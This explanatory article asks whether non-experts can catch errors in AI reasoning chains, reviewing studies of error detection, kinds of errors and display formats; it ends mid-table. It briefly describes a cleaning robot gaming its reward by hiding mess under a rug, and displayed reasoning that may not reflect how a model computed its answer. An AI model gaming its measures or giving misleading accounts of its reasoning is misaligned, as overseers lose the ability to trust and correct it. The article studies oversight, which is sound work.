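# Can a non-expert find the errors in an AI's step-by-step reasoning?

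## What it means to check a step-by-step answer

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time. Given a hard question, it commonly produces a chain of steps along with the answer, such as a derivation, a plan or a series of calculations. Each step is a statement or an action that relies on earlier steps, the question or outside knowledge. A reader can try to check the answer by checking the steps, but a non-expert may not be able to do this. A non-expert here is a person who understands the question but could not produce or confirm the answer alone. An expert in one subject can be a non-expert in another, like a cardiologist reading a tax analysis.

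### Why models write out steps

Developers first wanted written steps because they improved the answers. Around 2022, language models did badly on simple word problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that models would write out intermediate steps if a few worked solutions came before the question. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its examples gave only final answers, but when they included worked solutions it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, rose from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

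This is because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The number of layers limits how many operations can happen one after another for each token. But each new token joins the input for the next pass, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that Boolean circuits of constant depth can handle. With T intermediate steps, and an internal representation that grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains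 that with no limit on the number of intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because the tokens hold the record of the machine's work.

These theorems concern what a network could compute, and they do not require the intermediate text to make sense to a person. Wei and colleagues did find that meaningful steps helped their models. When a model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it performed about as well as it did with no steps. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites later experiments in which models reached correct answers through text that was meaningless to a reader, and it warns against treating such text as a record of the computation. A reader who checks the steps is therefore checking an argument for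 the answer, which may or may not be how the model reached it.

### What the user sees

Displayed reasoning, meaning the steps the user sees, comes in three forms. One is the raw text that the model generated before its answer. Users can usually read this text in models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to pass on the raw text from its own open-weight models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written for GPT-5.5, puts the length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer.

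The large companies withhold the raw reasoning text of their hosted models and offer a summary instead. OpenAI provides the summary only on request. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a separate model writes the summary, and the model that answers never receives it. Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text at all by default.

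The remaining form is an explanation written after the answer to justify it. Palod and colleagues produced these explanations by giving one model's answers to another model and asking it to argue that the answers were correct.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the reasoning trace, which the model generates, from its representation, the form in which a user sees it. A non-expert checks only the representation. If that is a summary or later explanation, it can leave out a flaw in the trace or contain one that the trace lacked.

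### Following, confirming, locating, accepting

People use "I checked the reasoning" to mean four different things. A short example from Anthropic's guide helps distinguish them. The problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The displayed steps are 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, and the answer is 21, the last nonzero remainder.

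Following a step means understanding what it states and how it connects to the others, while confirming it means having one's own grounds for thinking it true. Anyone with a calculator can confirm these three lines without understanding why repeated division should end at the greatest common divisor. It is at least as common to follow a step without being able to confirm it. For example, "The drug lowers blood pressure, so it will prevent strokes" is easy to follow, but most readers have no way to confirm it.

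Locating an error means naming the step where the chain goes wrong. Suppose the chain had ended with 7, the last multiplier, instead of the last remainder. All three lines of arithmetic would still be correct. A suspicious reader might divide both numbers by 7, get 153 and 66 exactly, and accept the answer, even though 7 is only a common divisor and not the greatest one. Another reader might correctly sense that the chain is flawed but blame the second line, and so fail to locate the error.

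A reader can also decide whether to accept the final answer by checking it directly, without reading the steps. 1071 is 21 × 51 and 462 is 21 × 22, and since 51 and 22 have no common factor, 21 is the greatest common divisor even if the steps contain errors. Sound steps and right answers do not always go together. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains from one model that ended in the right answer and found two that reached it by coincidence. Among 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, apart from a calculator error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step.

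Studies set different tasks. Lim and colleagues asked participants to choose a faulty step, "no error" or "I cannot determine". Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates only whether the AI's answer was correct. Their science and mathematics problems were at a level where these participants could engage with an explanation but would seldom be able to verify the answer. A high score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of ability at the other.

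### Checking and solving

For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to fill in than to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the general reason: anyone who can test candidate solutions could in principle find a correct one by trying them one after another, so the extra work in solving is the search. (The P versus NP question in computer science is, roughly, whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search.) In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to software. Finding a subtle bug in a large program is hard, but once someone points to a possible bug, it is much easier to decide whether it is one.

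But the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes partly from the choice of examples. Sudoku and similar puzzles belong to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy it is to check a proposed solution. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a program that eventually stops takes one line, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a new diet benefits people takes years, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

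A checker need not settle every case, because he can send back whatever he finds unclear and ask for something plainer. Those who trust the intuition can fairly point this out, but it doesn't help when an error sits in a passage that seems fine to him. A non-expert is poorly placed to know which of those passages contain errors.

A sudoku is easy to check because the finished grid can be tested without knowing how the solver filled it in. People turn to the steps when an answer offers no such test, and checking steps takes a lot of work. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which covers research that people delegate to AI agents, the checker has to work out what computation was intended, compare each step with it, and decide whether each difference is harmless or a mistake. Verifying that a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the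 analysis. A reader can't avoid this work by judging how the text reads, because, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues, generation produces plausible text, which may not have the reliability a checker needs.

Someone can make checking quicker by doing part of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a good set of test cases for a program. But a person who knows the subject has to prepare them. The usual comparison of checking with solving also assumes one person who could do both given time. A non-expert starts out able to do neither, so the useful question about any check is whether they already have the knowledge it requires.

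### Measures of success

Suppose a reader judges 100 answers from an AI system, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Rejected | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Her accuracy, the share of all her verdicts that are correct, is 65%, because she correctly accepted 40 answers and correctly rejected 25 out of 100. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. She accepted 65 answers and 25 of them were wrong, so her false trust is 38%. Someone tossing a coin would score 50% on both measures, so she does better than chance.

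Detection means reporting an error in a flawed chain, and a false alarm means reporting one in a sound chain. Suppose that every wrong answer in the table came from a flawed chain and every right one from a sound chain, and that she rejected an answer exactly when she thought she saw an error. Then her detection rate is 25 out of 50, or 50%, and her false-alarm rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. There is a trade-off between the two, because a reader who objects to every chain has a rate of 100% on both. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets automatic checkers the target of rejecting as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions rejected below a small fixed limit.

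Localisation means naming the step where the error occurs. If a checker picks the faulty step in 15 of 50 flawed reasoning chains, her localisation rate is 30%. To score this, researchers must know where the error is, so they often add one to a correct chain, which is called an injected error. Lim and colleagues made 42 such chains, each with a single mistake they had verified by hand.

False trust depends on the AI system as well as on the reader. If the same reader, who accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, uses a system that is right 90 times in 100, she accepts 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Her false trust falls to about 6%, although she is no better at finding errors. Her accuracy is 77%, below the 90% she would get by accepting every answer unread. Palod and colleagues controlled for this by showing each participant four right and four wrong answers, but a false-trust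 figure from such a study does not apply to a product with a different error rate.

Longer answers are also harder to judge correctly in full. If a reader judges each of ten steps correctly with probability 0.95, and the judgments are independent, she has a 0.95^10, or about 0.60, chance of judging the whole chain correctly. For twenty steps, the chance falls to 0.36. To reach 90% over ten steps, she would need to judge each step correctly about 99% of the time. On a flawless ten-step chain, she would wrongly flag at least one step about 40% of the time. If one of the ten steps were bad, she would flag it 95% of the time, but would flag it and nothing else only about 60% of the time.

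Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because a reader who has misunderstood a rule will misjudge every step that uses it, and a reader who is tired at step six is probably still tired at step seven. With a 0.95 chance of judging each step correctly, the chance of judging a whole ten-step chain correctly can be anywhere from 50%, if no two lapses fall on the same chain, to 95%, if a reader who misjudges one step always misjudges all ten. Clustered lapses raise the average chance of getting a whole chain right, but they concentrate the failures in particular people and particular chains. Assuming 0.95 for every step is also generous. In many chains nine steps are routine and the tenth needs specialist knowledge, and a non-expert's chance of judging that step correctly may be far lower.

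### From too little time to too little knowledge

The question of how people can check work like this entered AI research through the problem of training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" with the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office closely for several hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so they rely on quicker measures such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can score well on those by hiding the mess under a rug. The user can judge whether an office is clean but lacks the time to keep checking, so the paper discusses how to make the most of his limited attention.

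Six years later, Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used "scalable oversight" to mean supervising systems that may be better than their human overseers at most of the skills a task requires. Extra time may help such an overseer little. The term now covers methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a method in production.

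By late 2026 even specialists were struggling to keep up with the checking. In August an AI laboratory published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof that a computer program had checked line by line. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that four weeks later mathematicians still could not agree whether the formal version of one result meant what it was supposed to mean. The statements that people had to read themselves were a tiny part of the material, but they introduced 218 new definitions. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) expects that without changes in policy and culture, AI-generated proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Mathematicians have referees and proof-checking programs, but a patient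 with an AI-written treatment plan or an official with an AI-written cost estimate often has only the displayed steps.

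## What a reader must know to catch each kind of error

How well a patient or an official can check the displayed steps depends on the kind of mistake in them. A reader can find some mistakes with a calculator, but finding others requires a fact, a rule or an idea that appears nowhere in the answer. The table sorts errors by what the reader needs to find them.

| Error | Example | What the reader needs |
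|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | "18% of 250 is 54" | A calculator, which gives 45 |
| Contradiction between steps | In a travel plan, the train arrives at 14:10 and the traveller boards a connection at 13:50 | Attention |
| Misreading of the question | The question asks for a yearly cost and the answer gives a monthly one | The question |
| False outside fact | A budget relies on a tax exemption that no longer exists | The current law |
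| Rule used where its conditions fail | A car drives out at 30 km/h and back at 60 km/h, "so its average speed is 45 km/h" | Knowing when one can average speeds this way |
| Missing case | "x² = 3x, so x = 3" | Knowing that dividing by x loses the solution x = 0 |
| Wrong choice of method | An analyst ranks two hospitals by death rate, although one admits much sicker patients | Knowing what makes a comparison fair |

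A reader can in principle catch an arithmetic slip, a contradiction or a misreading using only the question and the steps. The other four errors require knowledge that the page does not supply, and nothing on the page shows that it is missing. In the driving example, the average of 30 and 60 is 45, but the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h as at 60 km/h, so its average speed is 40 km/h. Someone who has never considered the time spent at each speed will find the arithmetic correct and miss the error.

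*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a study of proofs by AI reasoning models, sorts errors into ten types by what went wrong in the logic. Several of these types belong in the lower half of the table. "Wrong division" means splitting a problem into cases that overlap or leave out a possibility, such as considering only functions that are always positive, always zero or always negative, when a function might also change sign. "Boundary neglect" means overlooking the edges of a range, as in the claim that √x has a well-defined slope everywhere from 0 to 1, although the curve is vertical at 0. "Hidden assumption" means applying a theorem without establishing its conditions. To catch these errors, a reader must already know that functions can change sign, that 0 needs a separate check, and that the theorem has conditions.

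Where the line between the two halves of the table falls depends on the reader. If a matrix is singular in one step and a later step multiplies by its inverse, the two steps contradict each other, but only someone who knows that singular matrices have no inverse will notice. A reader can also look up some outside facts. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines AI proofs that were long, well typeset and wrong in substance, and it names four recurring patterns, including citation fabrication and "premise smuggling". A non-expert may catch a fabricated citation by searching for the cited work and not finding it. A smuggled premise is harder to catch because the reader first has to notice that the argument depends on it. According to the paper, connecting the model to a document search, the usual proposal for reducing such errors, does not address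 premise smuggling. The paper's test covered only eight proofs, so it is better evidence that these errors occur than that they are common.

A wrong choice of method is probably the hardest error to catch by reading steps, because every step can be correct. In the hospital example, the deaths, admissions and percentages may all be right. The analyst made the mistake before the first line, by deciding to compare raw death rates, so a line-by-line check won't find it.

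### The minimum of x + 1/x

Suppose someone asks a model for the minimum of x + 1/x, where x is at least 2. The model answers that the minimum is 2 and gives a short proof. Subtracting 2 from the expression gives

x + 1/x − 2 = (x² − 2x + 1)/x = (x − 1)²/x.

A square is never negative and x is positive, so the right-hand side is at least 0. Therefore x + 1/x ≥ 2, and the minimum is 2.

A reader who checks only the algebra finds nothing wrong. She can put the terms over a common denominator, recognise x² − 2x + 1 as the square of x − 1, and agree that a square divided by a positive number cannot be negative. She can also substitute x = 2 and find that x + 1/x − 2 and (x − 1)²/x both equal 0.5. The inequality x + 1/x ≥ 2 is true for every x in the question. The final clause seems to restate the inequality, so she accepts it.

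For 2 to be the minimum of x + 1/x, the expression must never fall below 2, and it must equal 2 for some x in the range. The proof shows only the first condition. By the same reasoning, one could prove that x + 1/x ≥ 0, which is also true, and wrongly conclude that the minimum is 0.

A trained reader therefore asks where the expression equals 2. It does so only at x = 1, where (x − 1)²/x is zero, and the question excludes x = 1. The true minimum is 2.5, at x = 2. The reader can confirm this by subtracting 2.5 instead of 2, which gives (2x − 1)(x − 2)/(2x). This is zero at x = 2 and positive for every larger x.

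Someone who has never studied minima can still find out that the answer is wrong by trying numbers. At x = 2 the expression is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and at x = 3 it is about 3.33, which is even further from 2. Two trials don't prove that no other x gives 2, but they prompt the reader to ask why the values are so high. If x is at least 2, the sum is always more than 2 because 1/x is positive. This reader has detected the error without locating it, and may still think it is somewhere in the algebra.

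The mistake fits two rows of the table. A mathematician would say that the model treated a lower bound as a minimum without checking the condition for doing so. The model also answered a different question, because its proof uses only the fact that x is positive, and the minimum for all positive x is 2. A reader can notice that the proof never uses "x is at least 2" by comparing it with the question. An unused condition is one of the few clues to a missing piece that a non-expert can find on the page, though it is not always a sign of error, since questions often contain more information than the answer needs.

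Trying numbers worked here because anyone can calculate x + 1/x, but a patient reading a treatment plan cannot check it by trying two doses and comparing the results.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

Readers also miss errors when they have all the knowledge they need. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgments that needed little technical knowledge. Each of 800 crowdworkers in the United States saw one image with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about the scene, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable.

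The researchers started from chains of reasoning that both an AI model and human annotators had found free of errors. They introduced one of three kinds of error into some of these chains. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For an invented detail, they added something plausible that neither the image nor the description supported. They asked each participant, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?"

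The next table shows the share of participants who answered yes. A verdict is "right" if it matched the majority view of the people who originally labelled the scenario.

| Chain | All participants | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

The 15.5% for clean chains is the false-alarm rate. Omissions raised the share of people reporting an error only 24 points above it, compared with 54 for contradictions and 51 for invented details. As the right-hand columns show, people who saw a wrong verdict reported errors far more often, even when the reasoning was clean. Some of them were probably objecting to the conclusion and had not found a flaw in the steps. Participants were not asked to point to the faulty step, so the results cannot separate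 these people from those who did find a flaw.

Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but they can't catch an omission that way because the missing premise isn't on the page. Readers may also fill the gap themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that people assume a missing premise is too obvious to mention, and so never ask whether it is true. They concede that participants may sometimes have been right that the premise was too obvious to state.

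The 66% figure for invented details probably overstates how well non-experts would do on technical subjects. Participants could check the picture for the object or person the model had made up. In the first table's terms, the picture supplied the outside fact. A non-expert reading about drug interactions has no such picture to check the text against.

Readers also reported fewer errors when the wording was confident. Park and colleagues randomly gave each chain a hedged, neutral or confident tone by adding or removing words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages are lower than the three flawed conditions alone would produce, so they appear to include the clean chains, and part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The effect was largest for omissions.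 Tone had no measurable effect on how far people agreed with the verdict or how much they said they trusted the system, which suggests that confident wording worked more by making readers less watchful than by making the model more likeable or persuasive.

Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who read reasoning without errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust ratings were 3.12 and 3.23, respectively. Participants who noticed the error gave an average rating of 1.99.

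Omissions also seem to be the most common error in what models actually write. Park and colleagues collected explanations of 200 scenarios from six models and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. Omissions ranked first, at roughly 56–68%. This is probably a share of the errors, rather than of the chains as reported, because a separate test found errors of any kind in only 19–26% of GPT-5.2's own chains. Even that rate is doubtful, because the AI judge, given the same instructions, reported an error in 20% of chains known to be clean. The finding that omissions are the most common error is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how often they occur.

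AI checkers, like the human participants, tended to miss omissions, but one of them caught many more when told what to look for. It caught 31% of omissions when asked the same general question as the participants, and 79% when given definitions of the three error types, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. An instruction to search specifically for missing premises raised the catch rate to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half the clean chains. Park and colleagues did not try the definitions on people, although this would be easy to test.

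### How trained readers read a proof

Everyone in that study could understand the material. In a technical field, the reader must also judge whether one line follows from another. The clearest evidence on how people learn to do this comes from research on mathematics students.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates near the start of a course on writing proofs. Each student judged whether four short arguments by earlier students proved that a whole number is divisible by 3 if its square is. Only one was a valid proof. After a first reading, the students were right in 15 of their 32 judgments, wrong in 8 and unsure in 9.

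The students mostly noticed small, local faults such as a misused symbol. One line in one of the arguments contained four mistakes, and most students spent a long time trying to make sense of it without realising that the mistakes didn't affect the conclusion that followed. They were much worse at noticing that an argument proved the wrong thing. One of the four arguments starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3. It then sets n = 3m and correctly derives n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), but n = 3m is what the proof was supposed to establish. Apart from a slip in its last line, the argument proves the converse, that if a number is divisible by 3, so is its square.

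Four of the eight students accepted this argument at first, and only two rejected it. One who accepted it said she liked it, and later marked it as the easiest of the four arguments to understand. It was easy to follow, and she treated that as a reason to believe it. The only students who recognised the converse were the two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview.

By the end of the interviews, which lasted about an hour, the students were right in 26 of 32 judgments. Nobody had told them which arguments were valid. The interviewer had asked them to explain their thinking, answered general questions about how proofs work and had them reread all four arguments. This is encouraging but limited evidence about non-experts. The interviewer was also the students' course instructor, and she stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer in the last round. The students also already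 knew the few facts about multiples of 3 that the task required, so they needed to reread the arguments more than they needed to learn anything new.

The students said they read carefully, checked every step, and made sure each followed from the last. Selden and Selden concluded that such descriptions are a poor guide to whether someone can tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

Nine years later, Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed the same four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Cameras in the screen tracked each reader's gaze. Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, about what guessing would produce, and 11 of the 18 accepted the proof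 of the converse.

Total reading time did not differ significantly between mathematicians and students, but the two groups divided that time differently. Mathematicians spent 55% of it on the words, which carry most of the logic, compared with 45% for students. The rest went to formulas. Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for students, and nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

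Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants. A warrant is the reason one line follows from those before it, and authors often leave it out when they expect readers to supply it. A reader then has to decide whether the line needs a warrant, work out which one the author had in mind, and judge whether it is true. In one proof that Inglis and Alcock analysed in detail, mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines about 15 more times where a warrant was needed than where it was not, and students did so 5 more times. The students may therefore have sensed the gap but put less effort into filling it, though we can't be sure because eye movements show only where people look.

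That proof was of a true theorem, that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so checking the conclusion would not have revealed the error. The error is a false outside fact in the middle of the proof, that any number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has at least one prime factor that does too. This is true of 5, which is itself prime, but not of 9, whose only prime factor is 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the proof.

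Checking that line takes no more mathematics than putting x = 2 and x = 3 into x + 1/x, so a patient non-expert who knows what a prime number is could do it. But the line is one of nine, it sounds like something from a textbook, and nothing marks it as the one to test. The mathematicians probably had an advantage before they checked anything, because they know the standard statements about primes and would notice an unfamiliar one.

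Even within mathematics, this kind of experience takes time to build. *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (Weber, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which only six of thirteen mathematics majors rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. A non-expert can use part of the expert's method by stopping at each line and asking what would have to be true for it to follow. This may reveal a claim he can test or look up. If he can't judge the claim, he at least has a specific question for someone who can.

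### Disagreements among experts

The Loughborough mathematicians were unanimous about the three arguments with clear mistakes, but split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on whether the other three were valid. Five of the twelve rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider a genuine proof. Some objected to the style, but others had mathematical reasons. One mathematician thought a calculus argument was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

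Because twelve people from one department is a small sample, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed one argument from undergraduate calculus to 109 research mathematicians. The study again found substantial disagreement, with applied mathematicians accepting the argument more often than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. It seems more likely that they had seen the gap and thought it acceptable than that they had overlooked it, since many would be expected to change their minds on seeing a flaw they had missed.

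Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement when they asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. The two studies' results are compatible if the disputes are mainly about how much an author may leave unsaid. The mathematicians at Loughborough differed over whether a reader should have to supply a definition or a standard result, and none of them defended the false claim about prime factors.

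Experts may disagree about whether a missing step is an error or a reasonable shortcut, whereas a false statement is an error for every reader. This matters when measuring how well people detect errors, because researchers who delete a sentence from a chain of reasoning and count the result as flawed are assuming that a missing step is an error. A non-expert who demands that an AI spell everything out makes the same assumption, but with more reason, since he may be unable to fill in a step that an expert can fill in at once.

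### Errors that specialists marked in medicine, law and science

Most fields have nothing as definite as a proof, so it is harder to say what counts as an error in them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, March 2025) is a collection of long answers to difficult questions in which specialists marked the mistakes. The subjects include medicine, surgery, American law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote or drafted most of the flawed material, so the collection is a poor guide to how often current models go wrong, but it is more useful for seeing what specialists can find.

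For the medical part, the researchers picked 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians assessed each answer, with access to the internet but not the answer key, and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. In 97 cases, neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers set these aside because they could not tell whether the question was too hard, the key was wrong, or the British-trained doctors and the American exam followed different standards.

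On the other 222 questions, a single clinician recognised 92% of the correct answers as correct but only 44% of the flawed answers as flawed. For the flawed answers that the researchers could score, the clinician's account of what was wrong matched the reference account 34% of the time. Overall accuracy was 58%, lower than the 72% from rejecting every answer unread. The questions were deliberately hard and covered many specialties, and a general practitioner reading about a rare blood disorder is only partly an expert. A lay reader would know even less and would rarely spend half an hour on each answer.

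Specialists in law and surgery marked individual sentences. Three attorneys each read 522 sentences about contracts and evidence. At least two objected to 196 sentences, only one objected to 103, and none objected to 223. In surgery, two reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences. So for roughly a fifth of the sentences in each field, one qualified reader saw a problem that no other reviewer did. Some of those objections must have been false alarms, and some must have pointed to real errors that the other reviewers missed.

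Leaving out the disputed sentences makes the task easier, but saying what is wrong is still difficult. One lawyer identified 82% of the legal sentences that the reviewers had agreed were flawed, but gave the same reason as the reviewers for only 59%. A lawyer can often tell that a sentence misstates the law and still disagree with a colleague about which rule it breaks. The gap was much smaller in surgery, where three clinicians, deciding by majority vote, caught 90% of the flawed sentences in a sample and described the same problem in 85%.

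Flaws in reasoning also seem harder to identify when the conclusion is correct. In the programming part, annotators read explanations of why a program did or did not work. An expert's account of the flaw matched the reference account 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong conclusion about the program, but 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion for wrong reasons. Recchia and colleagues point out that experts may find it harder to agree on the flaw in such cases, which would lower the score even among careful readers. But the pattern resembles the one in the moral scenarios, where participants reported fewer errors in reasoning that led to a verdict they could accept.

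The science part comes closest to a non-expert's situation. It contains 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with a correct solution and a deliberately misleading one. GPT-4 drafted the misleading solutions, and specialists, most of them with doctorates, rewrote or adjusted the large majority. The researchers asked the specialists for errors subtle enough to fool someone with limited training, even if that person could use a calculator and search the internet for formulas and definitions. This rules out arithmetic slips and false facts that a quick search would expose, leaving mainly rules used outside their conditions, missing cases and unsuitable methods. Recchia and colleagues did not test whether the errors fooled non-experts.

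## How many errors people find inside and outside their own knowledge

Researchers who count the errors readers catch have mostly used either problems the readers could solve themselves or problems beyond them. The first kind tests how well readers notice a mistake in someone else's working. Readers of school-level material caught roughly 70% to 95% of the errors, depending on the study and the display. In the main study of harder material, readers accepted about half of the wrong answers, whether or not they saw the reasoning.

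### Mistakes in school arithmetic

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues showed worked solutions of GSM8K problems to 125 undergraduates at two American universities. All the students had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, where each tile measures 6 inches. The floor is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50.

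Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and each of the others contained a different kind of inserted error, such as an arithmetic slip, a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. A student who called a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step. Students had no time limit and took about a minute per solution.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays. The plain version set out the steps as paragraphs. The other three added a summary of the quantities in the question, gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared, and had buttons for moving through the solution. Of these three, one showed the text one step at a time, one turned the steps into lines of simple program code, and one drew them as a graph, with a box for each quantity and lines showing how it was calculated from the others.

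| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdict scores overstate how well students judged the solutions, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "wrong" every time without reading would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio so that every student would see all nine kinds of error in a session of 20 to 30 minutes. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study gives little information about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones.

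We can still estimate how many errors the students detected. Of every 100 solutions the plain-text group judged, 10 were correct and 90 contained an error, and the students judged 73.5 of the 100 correctly. If they were right about all 10 correct solutions, they detected 63.5 of the 90 errors, or 71%. If they were wrong about all 10, they detected 73.5 of the 90, or 82%. So they missed between 18% and 29% of the errors in arithmetic they could have done themselves. Students with the graph missed between 5% and 16%.

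Localisation is the better measure, because a student who answers "wrong" every time still has to identify the faulty step. Picking a step at random would succeed between 14% and 25% of the time. The graph group did far better than that, and much better than the plain-text group. Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether the localisation percentages are shares of all the flawed solutions or only of those the student had called wrong. If they cover only the solutions called wrong, plain-text readers found about half of all the faulty steps and graph readers about three quarters.

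All three interactive displays beat plain text on both verdicts and localisation, by more than chance would easily explain. The differences among the three were too small to rank them, and no display was reliably faster than another. The paper prints the same overall test result for verdicts, localisation and time, which is unlikely to be right for all three, so the comparisons between pairs of displays are more trustworthy. The colours, summary and buttons were tested together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

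### Six ways of writing the reasoning

Lim and colleagues also studied the effect of format, with 50 participants recruited in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve every problem under each of six instructions. One was just to think step by step, which produced a plain chain. The others were to answer directly, to make a plan and then carry it out, to split the problem into smaller questions, to fill in a general template for that type of problem, and to produce several chains and take the majority answer.

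The problems were school arithmetic, short logic puzzles and questions about passages the participants could read. Each injected error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. A careful reader could therefore find every error without outside knowledge.

Participants detected 163 of 173 errors, or 94%, if we count "I cannot determine" as a detection, as the researchers did. They raised false alarms on 32 of 227 sound chains, or 14%. The detection rate is probably inflated because each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some flawed and some sound. A mismatch between two versions could reveal an error to someone who had not checked any steps.

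Participants found it harder to locate the wrong step, and their success varied widely by format. In the next table, the first column covers only cases where a participant pointed to a step in a flawed chain. The last column shows how many of the 50 participants chose each format as the most helpful overall. Five saw no difference.

| Format | Named the right step | False alarms | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
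| Plain chain | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Smaller questions | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 | 11 |
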